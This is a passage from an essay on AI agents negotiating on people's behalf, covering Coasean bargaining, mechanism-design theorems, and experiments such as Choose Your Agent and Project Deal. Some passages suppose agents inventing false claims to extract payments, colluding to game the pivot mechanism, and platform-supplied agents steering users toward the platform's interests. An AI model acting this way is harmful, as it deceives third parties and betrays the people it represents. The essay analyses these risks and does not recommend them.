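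If both premises hold, people can themselves put a price on harms. In Krier's example, taxis pay a fee to cut through residential streets, and the fee varies with how much the residents mind. When a woman in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the fee to zero, or even pay her to come through, because the neighbours want her to get there. A fixed toll would still charge her, but an ordinary rule could exempt emergencies, so the advantage of bargaining lies in the many smaller cases that no rule-maker would think to list.

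His other main case is a developer who wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Today the two sides fight over the planning authority. With agents, the developer would look for the price at which every homeowner agrees, and build only if the site is worth that much to him. (Krier proposes a bargaining club and a tax on inflated claims to deal with owners who hold out for absurd sums.)

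The people with the most to gain may be future tenants, who don't yet know they would live in the building. Krier wants agents to represent them too, and he would make any coalition that blocks a building compensate them for their loss. This changes the case more than he acknowledges, because the homeowners began with the right to block the building, and the developer had to buy it from them. If they must pay for blocking it, they no longer own that right. Under the Coase theorem, compensation would be unnecessary because the tenants could add their money to the developer's offer.

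Krier's two modes of decision, payment for commercial matters and equal votes for neighbourhood character, are also hard to keep apart. The building is his main example of a dispute about neighbourhood character, yet in it the developer pays and nobody votes. Developers will say the matter is commercial, and neighbours will say it affects the kind of place they live in. Both are right, so somebody has to choose the mode, and agents for the two sides will presumably fight over that choice as hard as people now fight over planning permission.

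### What a market full of agents might look like

Krier describes what agents could do. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi and colleagues, examines what people would want from them and what firms would sell. Using an agent has no appeal in itself, so people will use one only if it decides better than they would, or about as well with far less effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to appear first where people already hire human ones, such as in property and job search, and expect people to delegate sooner when their wishes are simple. Somebody selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer may care about schools, light, noise and many other things. Krier similarly told the podcast that he would let an agent sell his records but not buy them.

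Encouragingly, a household that accepts money to put up with traffic is in a position more like the seller's. But the sums are tiny, and Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first where stakes are high. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on their work, Rothschild argues that this will change. Once businesses redesign themselves around agents, he says, the gains may come from small, frequent transactions that no human would bother with. The bargaining on Krier's street depends on Rothschild being right.

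On the supply side, the important question is who provides the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which a person takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends its customers the way a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent is convenient and has detailed information about the platform, but it may steer people towards choices that benefit the platform. The mother would therefore have good reason to decline if the delivery firm's app offered her a free agent to negotiate with the firm.

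Her own agent might also face such pressures. Human agents often take a percentage of the deal, partly because the best ones are scarce. Software can be copied for almost nothing, which should push prices down, unless results depend heavily on how much computing power the agent uses. Some providers may then give agents away and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. If a delivery company were one of the advertisers, her agent would have a conflict of interest in a dispute about delivery vans.

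Platforms could also deliberately keep transaction costs high. Rothschild argues that agents that talk to each other in ordinary language could nearly eliminate communication costs, but that platforms can prevent this by refusing to let outside agents in. They would then keep their customers and a disproportionate share of the surplus. He hopes for an open web of agents, though he admits that closed systems offer people safety that an open web would still have to establish. Better models alone won't bring transaction costs down, because those costs depend partly on platforms' business decisions.

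Agents should do well where firms profit from human weakness. Many people choose phone contracts that do not suit how they use their phones, and an agent can calculate which contract would suit them better. It can also bargain patiently because it doesn't get tired. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that start negotiating with many landlords at once in January 2026 for rentals in the summer of 2027.

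Firms will respond, however, and may make prices harder to compare, for instance by splitting them into fees that depend on unpredictable conditions. The internet has largely not made sellers of the same product charge the same price, although many economists expected it to. If agents match each buyer more closely to the product she likes best, that product will have fewer real competitors for her custom, which could widen price differences further. For these reasons the economists leave the overall effect on welfare open. That seems a fairer summary of present knowledge than Krier's confidence in the market, although they are making a forecast and he is describing a possibility worth working towards.

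### Who starts with the right

The firm has a reason to pay the residents only if the law lets them keep the vans out. If the law instead lets the vans through, the residents would not pay the firm enough to stay away, because the detour costs £12 and the vans do only £7 of harm. The vans come through under either rule, so the two rules are equivalent under the strong version of the Coase theorem. But the mother is worse off under the second rule. She bears £5 of harm and collects nothing, whereas under the first she could have collected £6 for the same harm.

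Krier accepts this and calls the allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and let democratic politics change them. On the podcast he suggested that an existing curfew on noise at eleven could mark when the right changes hands. Before eleven you would pay your neighbour to be quiet, and after eleven he would pay you to put up with his party.

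This works where the law is already clear, but it helps less where the law has never addressed the question. One of the hosts of Justified Posteriors asked about a colleague who never showers. Krier's instinct was that the colleague should be free not to, because he isn't harming anybody. The hosts replied that he was. They were joking, but people who agree that we should be free unless we harm others can still disagree about what counts as harm. Agents will raise more of these disagreements, because they make it worthwhile to argue about harms that were once too small to mention.

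A right to cause harm can also tempt people to cause more of it. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser who isn't liable for damage might enlarge his herd just so that the farmer pays him to shrink it. A farmer who is entitled to damages might plant a worthless strip of land just to be paid for abandoning it. Coase thought such tricks would affect only the size of the payment and not the final use of the land. This is somewhat reassuring when people need real cattle or crops to attempt them. But an AI agent could announce a loud party every Friday for someone who has never given one, and collect payments from all the neighbors to cancel it. Or it could claim a sensitivity to noise that its principal doesn't have. Easier bargaining makes these false claims easier too, so a bargaining system needs some way to check them.

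### When the poor sell cheaply

So far the starting rights have changed who pays, but not which vans use the street. This no longer holds when money is tight. Suppose a street has one poor family, and a detour costs the firm £6 a day. If the family has a right to quiet, it won't sell that right for less than £8 a day. If it has no such right, it can afford to pay only £3 a day for quiet.

If the family holds the right, it turns down the firm's £6 and the vans go round. If it doesn't, it offers £3, the firm refuses, and the vans come through. Both outcomes are efficient because no further deal would benefit both sides. The strong version of the theorem fails here because the family cannot pay what quiet is worth to it, and being able to pay is one of Medema's conditions. The endowment effect, the gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay to get it, may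 also explain some of the difference. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for this effect or reproduce it faithfully.

He also gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Suppose people in one town would each accept a factory's smoke for £50 a month, and people in a poorer town would accept it for £10. The factory goes to the poorer town. This is efficient, but the smoke does the same damage to people's lungs in either town.

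There is still a case for allowing the sale. The people in the poorer town would rather have both the smoke and the money than neither, and a ban would leave them with clean air and the same unpaid bills. If the complaint is that they are poor, giving them money is a better remedy. That reply is strong if somebody will actually do so, but otherwise it leaves a system that reliably moves pollution towards people with few alternatives.

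Krier hopes that agents will help the poor to organise. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the smoke. If the factory's only other choice is the town that wants £50, the poorer residents could together demand almost £50 instead of £10. But if the factory can also choose another poor town, that town's coalition can undercut them, and the price falls back towards £10.

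His other proposal is public funding. Governments or charities could provide basic agents to people who cannot afford them, as public defenders represent people in court. Or they could hand out vouchers, as Sweden does for schools, so that people choose their own provider. Krier would subsidise agents generously for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but not for arguments about parking or lawn ornaments. He expects the cost to fall, and he points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. One reader at the Cosmos Institute doubted the comparison, because agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do, and some early experiments have found that stronger agents get better deals.

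A public agent can keep a poor family from accepting £6 when it could have had £11, or from missing the offer altogether, but it cannot give the family more to bid with. On the street with one family, even the best agent would still report that its principal can pay £3. Krier also suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of "agent wealth" to spend as they like. An allowance that people can use only to run their agents has the same limit, but one they can use in bids is close to a cash transfer and would directly address the family's lack of money. The two versions would cost very different amounts, so anyone proposing publicly funded agents should specify which they mean.

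Officials would also have to decide which disputes qualify for a subsidy. A dispute over vans on a street might be treated as a parking matter and get no subsidy, or as a matter of a child's health and get one. Krier prefers to combine targeted support with an allowance that people can use for anything, which at least spares officials from settling every such case.

### Effort as a signal

Some transaction costs are useful because they show how much people want something. If a good job application takes an evening to write, an employer who receives thirty knows that thirty people were willing to give up an evening. Now suppose a thousand people would accept the job if offered it, and each has an agent that can write a good application with no effort from them. All thousand apply. The employer now has a thousand applications to read and can no longer tell which ones come from the thirty people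 who really want the job.

Each applicant acted sensibly, but together they made the market worse. One reader raised this objection with Krier, and Shahidi and colleagues raise it too, citing evidence that employers already face a flood of applications written with AI. Something similar could happen to the council. Today, a councillor who receives three letters about traffic knows that three people cared enough to write. If every household's agent objects to everything that might slightly inconvenience the household, she will receive hundreds of letters and learn very little about who minds most.

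The employer could use her own agent to read the applications or interview the applicants. That would save her time, and at least one field study suggests that applicants can do better when an AI interviews them. But the applicants' agents will learn what the interviewer rewards, so the employer may not recover the lost information.

A more direct remedy is to charge for messages now that writing them takes little effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posts, and they note that Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents for visiting. A fee is less wasteful than an evening of writing because somebody receives the money. But a £20 fee is a much greater burden for a poor applicant than for a rich one. Free evenings are more evenly distributed, though a parent with two jobs has few of them.

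Rationing might work better in some cases. If each household could lodge five objections a year, an objection would again show that the household cared, whatever its income. Agents would still help by telling people which five decisions mattered most to them. Rationing fits the council's problem better than the van's, since nobody would want to use one of their five objections on a parcel.

### Harms without a price

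Krier would still rely on the state. If the delivery firm agrees to a fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay, and no agent may help its principal commit a crime. He concedes that a government can break its own promises, because no higher authority can enforce them. He also told Justified Posteriors that he would keep some things outside the market, including reciprocity and being a good neighbour. Someone who is used to being paid for every noisy evening may be less inclined to put up with one as a favour.

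The firmest limit Krier accepts on bargaining concerns catastrophes. Somebody who plans to release a pathogen does not want to bargain, and if a new technology let one person threaten a whole civilisation, he would want the state to ban its use. Bargaining fails here because the dead cannot receive compensation, the attacker could never afford to pay it, and paying him to stop would encourage others to make the same threat.

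Some of these reasons also apply to risks much smaller than a catastrophe. A small haulage firm that carries explosives through a town might offer each resident a few pence for the risk, and many would accept. But if the lorry blew up, the firm would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so it has less reason to drive carefully than if it had to pay in full. Compulsory insurance can help, because the insurer then has money at stake and can refuse to cover a careless firm. Where no insurer would take on the risk, a ban is still better, even if bargaining is cheap.

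## Private information and holdouts: why free bargaining can still fail

Easy communication helps people start bargaining, but they may still bluff and lose a deal that both of them wanted. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some of these losses are unavoidable when a buyer and a seller each keep their value secret. The theorem matters for AI representatives because it covers every possible way of bargaining, including ways nobody has invented yet.

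### One household and one firm

Suppose a single household has a right to quiet, and a firm wants to send a van past it as a shortcut. The disturbance would cost the household between £0 and £1, and the shortcut would save the firm an amount in the same range. Every amount is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Ideally, the van would come through whenever the firm would save more than the household would lose.

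They could each write down a price at the same moment. If the firm's is higher, the van passes and the firm pays the average of the two. This would work perfectly if both wrote down their true values, but the household gains by asking for a bit more and the firm by offering a bit less. When each side bluffs as well as it can, a household with cost $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a firm with saving $s$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{12}$. So a household that would lose 40p asks for 52p, a firm that would save 60p offers 48p, and the van goes round. They agree only if the saving exceeds the cost by at least 25p.

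Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary rule does better on average in this example without money from outside. To see how much is lost, let $d$ be the gap between saving and cost. Positive gaps have probability density $1-d$, so the expected surplus is

$$\int_0^1 d(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \tfrac{1}{6} \quad\text{with full efficiency, and}\quad \int_{1/4}^1 d(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \tfrac{9}{64} \quad\text{with the best rule.}$$

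The best rule captures about 84% of the possible surplus even though it misses 44% of the deals worth making, because the missed deals would have produced only small gains.

Ideally, a deal would go through exactly when it creates a surplus, nobody would expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider would have to put in money. The general theorem is that no mechanism has all three properties if the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges.

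Neither side has a reason to lie if its payment doesn't depend on what it reports. A broker who wants honest reports could therefore charge the firm the household's cost and pay the household the firm's saving. With a cost of 40p and a saving of 60p, he collects 40p and pays out 60p, leaving him short by 20p, the whole surplus. On average he is short by 1/6 of a pound, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would work.

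A profit-seeking broker does more damage than the bluffing. A platform that controlled the only channel between the two sides would maximise its profit by letting the van through only if the gap were at least 50p. Half of the possible surplus would be lost, and the platform would take part of the rest.

The theorem applies only when the range of the firm's possible savings overlaps with the range of the household's possible losses. If everybody knows that the firm saves at least £7 and the household loses at most £5, a fixed price of £6 works every time. The proof also assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to people however much they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences do not depend too strongly on what they privately know.

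With one household and one firm, the result does little to weaken Krier's case for bargaining. Capturing 84% of the possible surplus is much better than banning the vans, which creates no surplus in this example, or letting every van through, which creates none on average because the firm's savings and the household's bother cancel out.

### Why faster agents do not escape

Two agents exchanging a million offers a second can still miss a deal that two tired people would miss. Suppose the agents haggle by some elaborate procedure, and each follows the strategy that serves its principal best. A machine could produce the same result without the haggling if each principal typed in her value and the machine worked out what the two agents would have done.

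Every bargaining procedure has an equivalent in which people report their values honestly, a result economists call the revelation principle. If a principal could gain by reporting a false value in the equivalent procedure, she could also have gained in the original haggling by having her agent act as if that value were true, so the agent's strategy would not have been the best one. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no honest procedure has all three properties. The agents' speed, patience and eloquence make no difference to that result.

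Delay can also be useful because it reveals information. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Cramton, 1984), bargainers who expect large gains settle early, so by waiting, a party can show that it has little to gain from a deal. This information emerges sooner when waiting is more burdensome. If AI agents make waiting easier, a household may have to hold out longer to show the same thing.

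Agents might do better by bargaining over many trips at once. A household that could turn vans away on only 100 days a year would not use one up when nobody was at home. Rationing objections to the council relies on the same idea. A limit like this works when the bother varies from day to day, but it would not reveal a lasting difference between households, such as a child's asthma. Economists are still working on the theory of even small bundles. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study negotiations over two assets instead of one and call this a minimal departure from the classical models.

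### When everybody has a veto

The problem gets much worse on a street with many households. Suppose each of $n$ residents has a private cost between £0 and £1 a day, with every amount equally likely, and the firm gains 75p per resident. The average cost is 50p, so the deal is nearly always worth making. Every resident has a veto, and the firm must offer all of them the same price $p$.

Each resident accepts with probability $p$, so all of them accept with probability $p^n$, and the firm's expected profit is

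$$p^n\,(0.75n - np).$$

This is highest at $p = 0.75n/(n+1)$. With ten residents the firm offers 68p each.

| Residents | Firm's best price | All accept | Deal is efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38p | 37.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 50p | 25% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 63p | 9.5% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 68p | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 73p | 0.007% | over 99.99% |

As the street grows, the deal becomes less likely to happen, even though it is more certain to be worth making. The firm's greed is not the main reason, because even if it offered the residents its entire gain, 75p each, all ten would accept only 5.6% of the time.

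The deal can still fail if the firm drops the single price, asks each household what it would accept, and pays them different sums. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved under very mild conditions that when everybody must agree and private values are independent, the probability of an efficient agreement goes to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the deal is efficient.

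In a large group, one household's claim hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead, so each household has little reason not to claim the full £1. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the firm would have to pay every household close to £1 whatever it claimed, but the firm gains only 75p per household. If it gained £1.10 per household, it could pay everyone £1 and the deal could go ahead. So large groups can bargain successfully when the gain is big enough to pay everyone as if they were the worst affected.

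If the firm holds the right to pollute, residents have a reason to understate the harm instead of overstating it. In *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, Neeman (1999) considers a town whose residents must pay a factory to pollute less. A resident who understates how much she minds the pollution pays less but makes it more likely that the town fails to raise enough. In a bigger town, her contribution has less effect on the result, but honesty still raises her payment by as much, so once the town is big enough, everybody understates.

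Oil fields may be a real example. Their owners generally agree that running a field as a single unit is efficient, because separate wells drain the same oil. Yet *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) cites figures showing that as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unitised in 1975, more than a century after petroleum was first discovered in America. These owners had a lot of money at stake and could afford lawyers, so the cost of negotiating probably didn't stop them.

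Adding people makes a deal harder to reach only when they can veto it. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because someone who asks too much loses the sale to somebody else. If the van can use any of five parallel streets, residents who ask too much lose the vans to another street. A developer who needs one particular site has no such choice. Krier's delivery routes are therefore a more promising case for bargaining than his ugly building.

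### Staying away from the table

Bargaining can also fail when nobody has private information. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) point out that in truly voluntary bargaining, people first decide whether to take part, and then those who do make a deal among themselves.

Suppose the firm has the right to use the street and wants £11 a day to stay away. Ten households each value quiet at £3, so it is worth £30 to them together. If all ten take part, they pay £1.10 each. But any one of them could stay out and enjoy the quiet for free, because the other nine would still pay. The same is true of each remaining household until only four are left, paying £2.75 each. If one of those four leaves, the deal collapses, because quiet is worth only £9 to the other three.

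One possible outcome is that four households pay and six do not, which is efficient but unfair. It is also fragile, because each of the four gains only 25p. If taking part costs 30p in time or computing, nobody takes part. Dixit and Olson found the same fragility in their model, where even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome.

The households also have to decide which four will turn up. If they can't agree, and each attends with the same probability, that probability settles at about 7%, and at least four turn up on about three days in a thousand. An AI representative could attend for almost nothing, but one that serves its principal well will often advise her to let the neighbours pay.

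*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's game, in which groups fell short of full efficiency but by less than the theory predicts. It is unclear whether AI agents would do as well. If people take part out of decency or habit, an agent told to get the best deal may not.

Agents might still help by making it easier to reopen talks. Okada, a game theorist, studies a bargaining game in which any contract comes up for renegotiation if some people have stayed out. That makes free riding less attractive, because households that stay out can't rely on the others' deal to last.

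### Krier's bargaining club

Krier's answer to holdouts is the bargaining club described earlier, which combines homeowners' private minimum prices into one offer at a common price. He says no homeowner gains by overstating her minimum, but that depends on when the common price is set.

If the developer puts a price per household in a sealed envelope before anybody reports, a homeowner loses nothing by entering her true minimum. She then accepts any price that is good enough for her, while a higher figure could only make her miss a deal she wanted. But the club makes people honest without making the deal more likely, because this is the same take-it-or-leave-it offer as in the table above, which all ten households accept about 2% of the time.

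If the reports set the price, a resident can gain by overstating her cost. Suppose two residents have costs of 0.2 and 0.6, and a firm gains 2. When both are honest, the clearing price for each resident has to be 0.6, since anything lower would leave the second worse off. The first gains 0.4 and the second gains nothing. If the second reports 0.9 instead, the firm pays 1.8 in total, which it will still accept. She now gains 0.3 and her neighbour gains 0.7.

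She takes almost no risk by doing this. She would have gained nothing by being honest, so she loses nothing if the deal fails, although her neighbour loses 0.4. Suppose she knows that she has the higher cost, but knows only that the firm's gain is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 2. Her best report is then 0.8, which reduces the chance of a deal from 40% to 20%.

In a large club, most members have less reason to inflate their figures, because theirs won't set the price. Still, the price depends on the highest figure, so one member can spoil the deal. The club could drop the highest figures, but then it would be overruling the people who mind most.

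### Taxing the price people name

Krier would discourage absurd claims with what he calls a Harberger-style tax, after the economist Arnold Harberger. In the usual version, an owner names a price for her property, pays a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. Naming a high price protects her from a sale but raises her tax.

Let $v$ be what the property is worth to her, $p$ the price she names, $t$ the tax rate and $S(p)$ the chance that somebody buys at that price. Her expected payoff is

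$$S(p)\,p + \big(1 - S(p)\big)\,v - t\,p.$$

At the honest price $p = v$, the derivative of this expression is $S(v) - t$. She therefore has no reason to move away from honesty when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale. For example, suppose that quiet is worth £100 to her, there is a 10% chance that someone will buy it at that price, and the tax is 10%. Asking for an extra pound adds 10p to what she expects from a sale and 10p to her tax. (It also makes a sale slightly less likely, but at £100 she doesn't mind whether she sells.)

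A single tax rate won't make every owner honest, because the chance of a sale varies from owner to owner. If the buyer's value could be anything from 0 to 1 and the tax is 50%, only an owner who values her property at 0.5 will state her true value. An owner who values it at 0.2 asks for 0.35, while one who values it at 0.8 asks for only 0.65 to save tax and may have to sell for less than the property is worth to her.

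On a street where every household must agree, the chance of a sale might be 2%, and a 10% tax on the values they declare would make everybody understate them. The tax also falls hardest on those with the most to lose. A mother of an asthmatic child, for example, would have to pay tax every year on the truthful price she put on her child's health.

### Paying for the difference you make

The pivot mechanism makes honest reporting each person's best strategy, without anyone having to know the chance of a sale. Everyone reports how much each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Anyone whose report changes the result pays a charge equal to the net loss that change causes the others.

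In the opening example of the street, the firm gains £12 a day and the three households lose £5, £2 and nothing. The vans come through because the firm's gain is more than the households' total loss of £7. The firm pays that £7 because there would be no vans without it. The mother does better to report her true loss of £5 than to claim £11 to keep the vans out. The false claim would change the result and cost the others £10, so she would have to pay £10 for quiet that is worth £5 to her.

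But the mother then breathes the fumes and receives nothing. If each household's compensation rose with its own claim, they would all exaggerate again. For them to claim honestly and still agree to the vans, each would have to receive the most it could have claimed without stopping them: £10 for the mother, £7 for the neighbour and £5 for the end house. That comes to £22 a day, but the firm pays only £7, so an outsider would have to put in £15 to secure a surplus of £5. This is the same shortfall as the broker's, and it grows with every household that has to agree.

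Groups can also cheat the mechanism easily. If the mother and her neighbour each claim £20, the vans stay out, and neither pays anything because the other's claim would have been enough on its own. Human neighbours might find this awkward to arrange, but it would be much easier for agents that talk to each other all day.

Even without collusion, agents may not be honest under a mechanism that makes honesty their best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested the simplest such mechanism, an auction in which the highest of three bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid. The bidder with the highest value, 90, should have bid 90. One small language model did so in all 30 trials. Another did so only once, and otherwise bid anything from 75 to 100. It still won every time, so checking only the winners would not have revealed the errors. Better models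 would probably learn the rule, but a person who relies on a mechanism's guarantee should first test her agent under that mechanism.

### Making people take part

Without outside money, the remaining option is to make participation less than voluntary. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an earlier scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that produces efficient outcomes and honest reporting without a subsidy. But some people, knowing their own values, expect to lose by joining, so the scheme works only if they have no right to refuse.

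A small amount of compulsion can make a deal much more likely. Suppose the ten residents' costs again range from £0 to £1, but the council now lets an offer bind the whole street once six accept. The firm offers 70p each, for a total of £7, and keeps a profit of 50p. At least six residents accept about 85% of the time, compared with 2% when everyone had a veto. Residents still vote honestly because the price is fixed in advance. However, a resident with a cost of £1 can be forced to take a 30p loss.

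Neeman suggests changing the rights before people start to bargain. Residents who hold the whole right to quiet exaggerate how much they mind the noise, and residents who hold none of it understate how much they mind, so dividing the right can make these incentives offset each other. For example, the firm might have the right to send vans until noon and the residents the right to stop them afterwards. Under some conditions, voluntary bargaining over the rest of the day is then fully efficient. Under others, an arbitrator still has to impose the result, but little coercion is needed.

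The right division depends on how much people tend to mind and how much firms tend to gain. Neeman notes that if any division works, a range of them will, so legislators would need to write rules only for broad classes of dispute. That is still more than Krier asks of the state, which he thinks should mainly define rights and enforce contracts. A government that followed Neeman would choose the rights partly so that bargaining could succeed, and would sometimes overrule people who said no. Dixit and Olson also end with a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Lehrer and Neeman reach a harsher result for large groups. If the mechanism treats everybody alike, bargaining either changes almost nothing or violates somebody's rights.

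### Agents that can prove what they say

All these theorems assume values are private. The firm's agent could perhaps prove what the detour costs by showing fuel bills and route data, and secure hardware might let it do so without revealing anything else. With two parties, proof from one side is enough for every worthwhile deal to go through. If the household knows the shortcut saves the firm 60p, it can ask for 60p whenever its own cost is lower.

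The firm would then gain nothing, so it has good reason not to show its accounts. But if everybody knows that firms can prove their savings, those with small savings will do so to get a lower price, and the residents will conclude that a firm that stays silent is saving a lot. The residents can't reliably draw that conclusion if some firms really have no proof to offer.

On a street of thirty, seeing the firm's accounts would not help much, because the table above already treats its gain as known. The deal fails because of the residents' private information, which is harder to prove than the firm's gain. No document shows how much a neighbour dislikes noise. A medical record can show that a child has asthma, but many people would rather forgo 70p a day than let a delivery firm's software read their medical records.

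A mediator may not need residents to prove their costs if it can compare their claims with each other. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that this can restore efficiency in large groups when residents' costs tend to rise and fall together, for instance because they have all read the same research on a pollutant. But in the simplest version of the scheme, residents with high costs receive money only if every resident claims a high cost. This almost never happens in a large town, so the payment has to be enormous when it does. Residents seem unlikely to accept daily fumes in return for such a small chance of being paid.

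A more practical idea is to let a neutral program inspect the agents instead of questioning the residents. An agent that has talked to the neighbour for months may have a fair estimate of how much she minds the noise, and could reveal it only to the program. This would change the premises if the estimate were accurate and the neighbour had not shaped it. But once she knows that a program will read what her agent believes, she has a reason to complain to the agent more.

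## Gains from bargaining through agents, and who receives them

However agents bargain, private information limits the surplus they can reach. Experiments can measure how much of that surplus they capture and how they divide it. Suppose two people must divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the other gets the reverse. If they split both goods evenly, they get 150 points each, or 300 in total. If each takes all of the good they prefer, they get 200 each, or 400 in total. Albayaydh and Zhao gave this problem to agents based on two small language models. When the agents simply talked, their deals captured about 75% of the possible total, the same as an even split. Requiring offers in a fixed format raised this to about 83% for one model but hardly helped the other.

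The researchers could calculate these percentages because they had set in advance what the goods were worth to each side, which economists call inducing values. In experiments with people, the experimenter tells a participant that a red chip is worth a certain sum to her and pays her accordingly. This makes the surplus easy to measure, but the agent doesn't have to find out what she wants. When people trade their own belongings, the agent does have to find out, but nobody can measure the surplus exactly, because only the owner of a snowboard knows what it is worth to her.

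### Trading chips with an advisor, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips that had been assigned values for the experiment. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. Each game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much value they had gained.

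Each group played three games, with help from the same language model in a different role each time. As an advisor, it suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't stop the move. Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI.

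| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in share of possible surplus captured | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Proposals made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Value of an accepted trade proposed with the AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Value of an accepted trade proposed without it | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. Groups without AI had captured 53.7% of the possible surplus, and groups with access to the delegate captured about a sixth more. This benefit is promising but not yet established. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but the experiment compared three kinds of help with the baseline, which made a chance finding more likely. After correction for this, the p-value was 0.10. The baseline also came from an earlier experiment with different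 people.

### Did people get in the way?

The researchers say the delegate did better because its offers bypassed what they call a human filter and reached the other players unedited. People like small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which seem fair but leave some of the surplus unclaimed. Players with an advisor changed 29% of the offers they requested from it, and they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it. Players with a coach changed their own offers only 30% of the time after reading its comments, and they kept their first decision on whether to accept another player's offer 96% of the time.

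This filtering happened, but it doesn't explain the results well. Players accepted almost as many AI-assisted offers in advisor games (158) as in delegate games (160), and those trades were worth nearly as much in advisor games. Most of the difference came from trades people proposed without help, which were worth 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. In simulations, groups made up entirely of AI agents captured 59.5% of the surplus, no better than the about 62% that groups with a delegate captured while making half their proposals themselves.

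The delegate's bolder offers may have improved the whole market. Players who never used it for their own proposals captured 21.6% more than players in the earlier games without AI, and slightly more than the players who did use it. If so, a household with no agent could benefit from its neighbours' agents. But the p-value was 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after, and people who chose to play unaided may simply have been better at the game. The researchers suspect that this difference in skill partly explains the result, because players who turned down the advisor gained nothing, although just as many good AI offers were available.

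Time pressure may have mattered too. The AI took about ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to reply, so anyone with an advisor had to read and revise its suggestion in a hurry. The researchers also chose not to tell players that the AI was better than most people at the game. Under those conditions, preferring to keep control seems sensible. The researchers suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its principal objects within a set time.

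Induced values probably make human interference look worse than it would be between neighbours. The value of every chip in the game was fixed in advance, so a player who edited an offer could not add information about what she wanted. A mother who edits her agent's offer may know that her child will be home from school next week. The game also lasted only one session, and a small, even swap that wastes points over nine turns might be worth making with a neighbour you will see for years. Players did not know that others were using AI, and might have been warier if they had.

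### A market for real belongings

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system for a week without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

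One of them received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had evidently chosen a snowboard to his taste without accounting for the fact that he needed only one. A game with induced values could not have exposed this mistake, because the experimenters would have told the agent what a second snowboard was worth.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees knew that only one market would count, but they didn't learn which until they had answered a survey about all four. It was one of the two with only Opus. Because every market had the same people and belongings, and Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed markets, the comparison between models is fairly convincing.

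Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did.

The differences in price show how the surplus was divided, since every dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer. The additional deals could have increased the total surplus, but Opus may have beaten weaker agents to deals that somebody would have made anyway. Anthropic's design can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no independent measure of what a sale was worth to the people involved.

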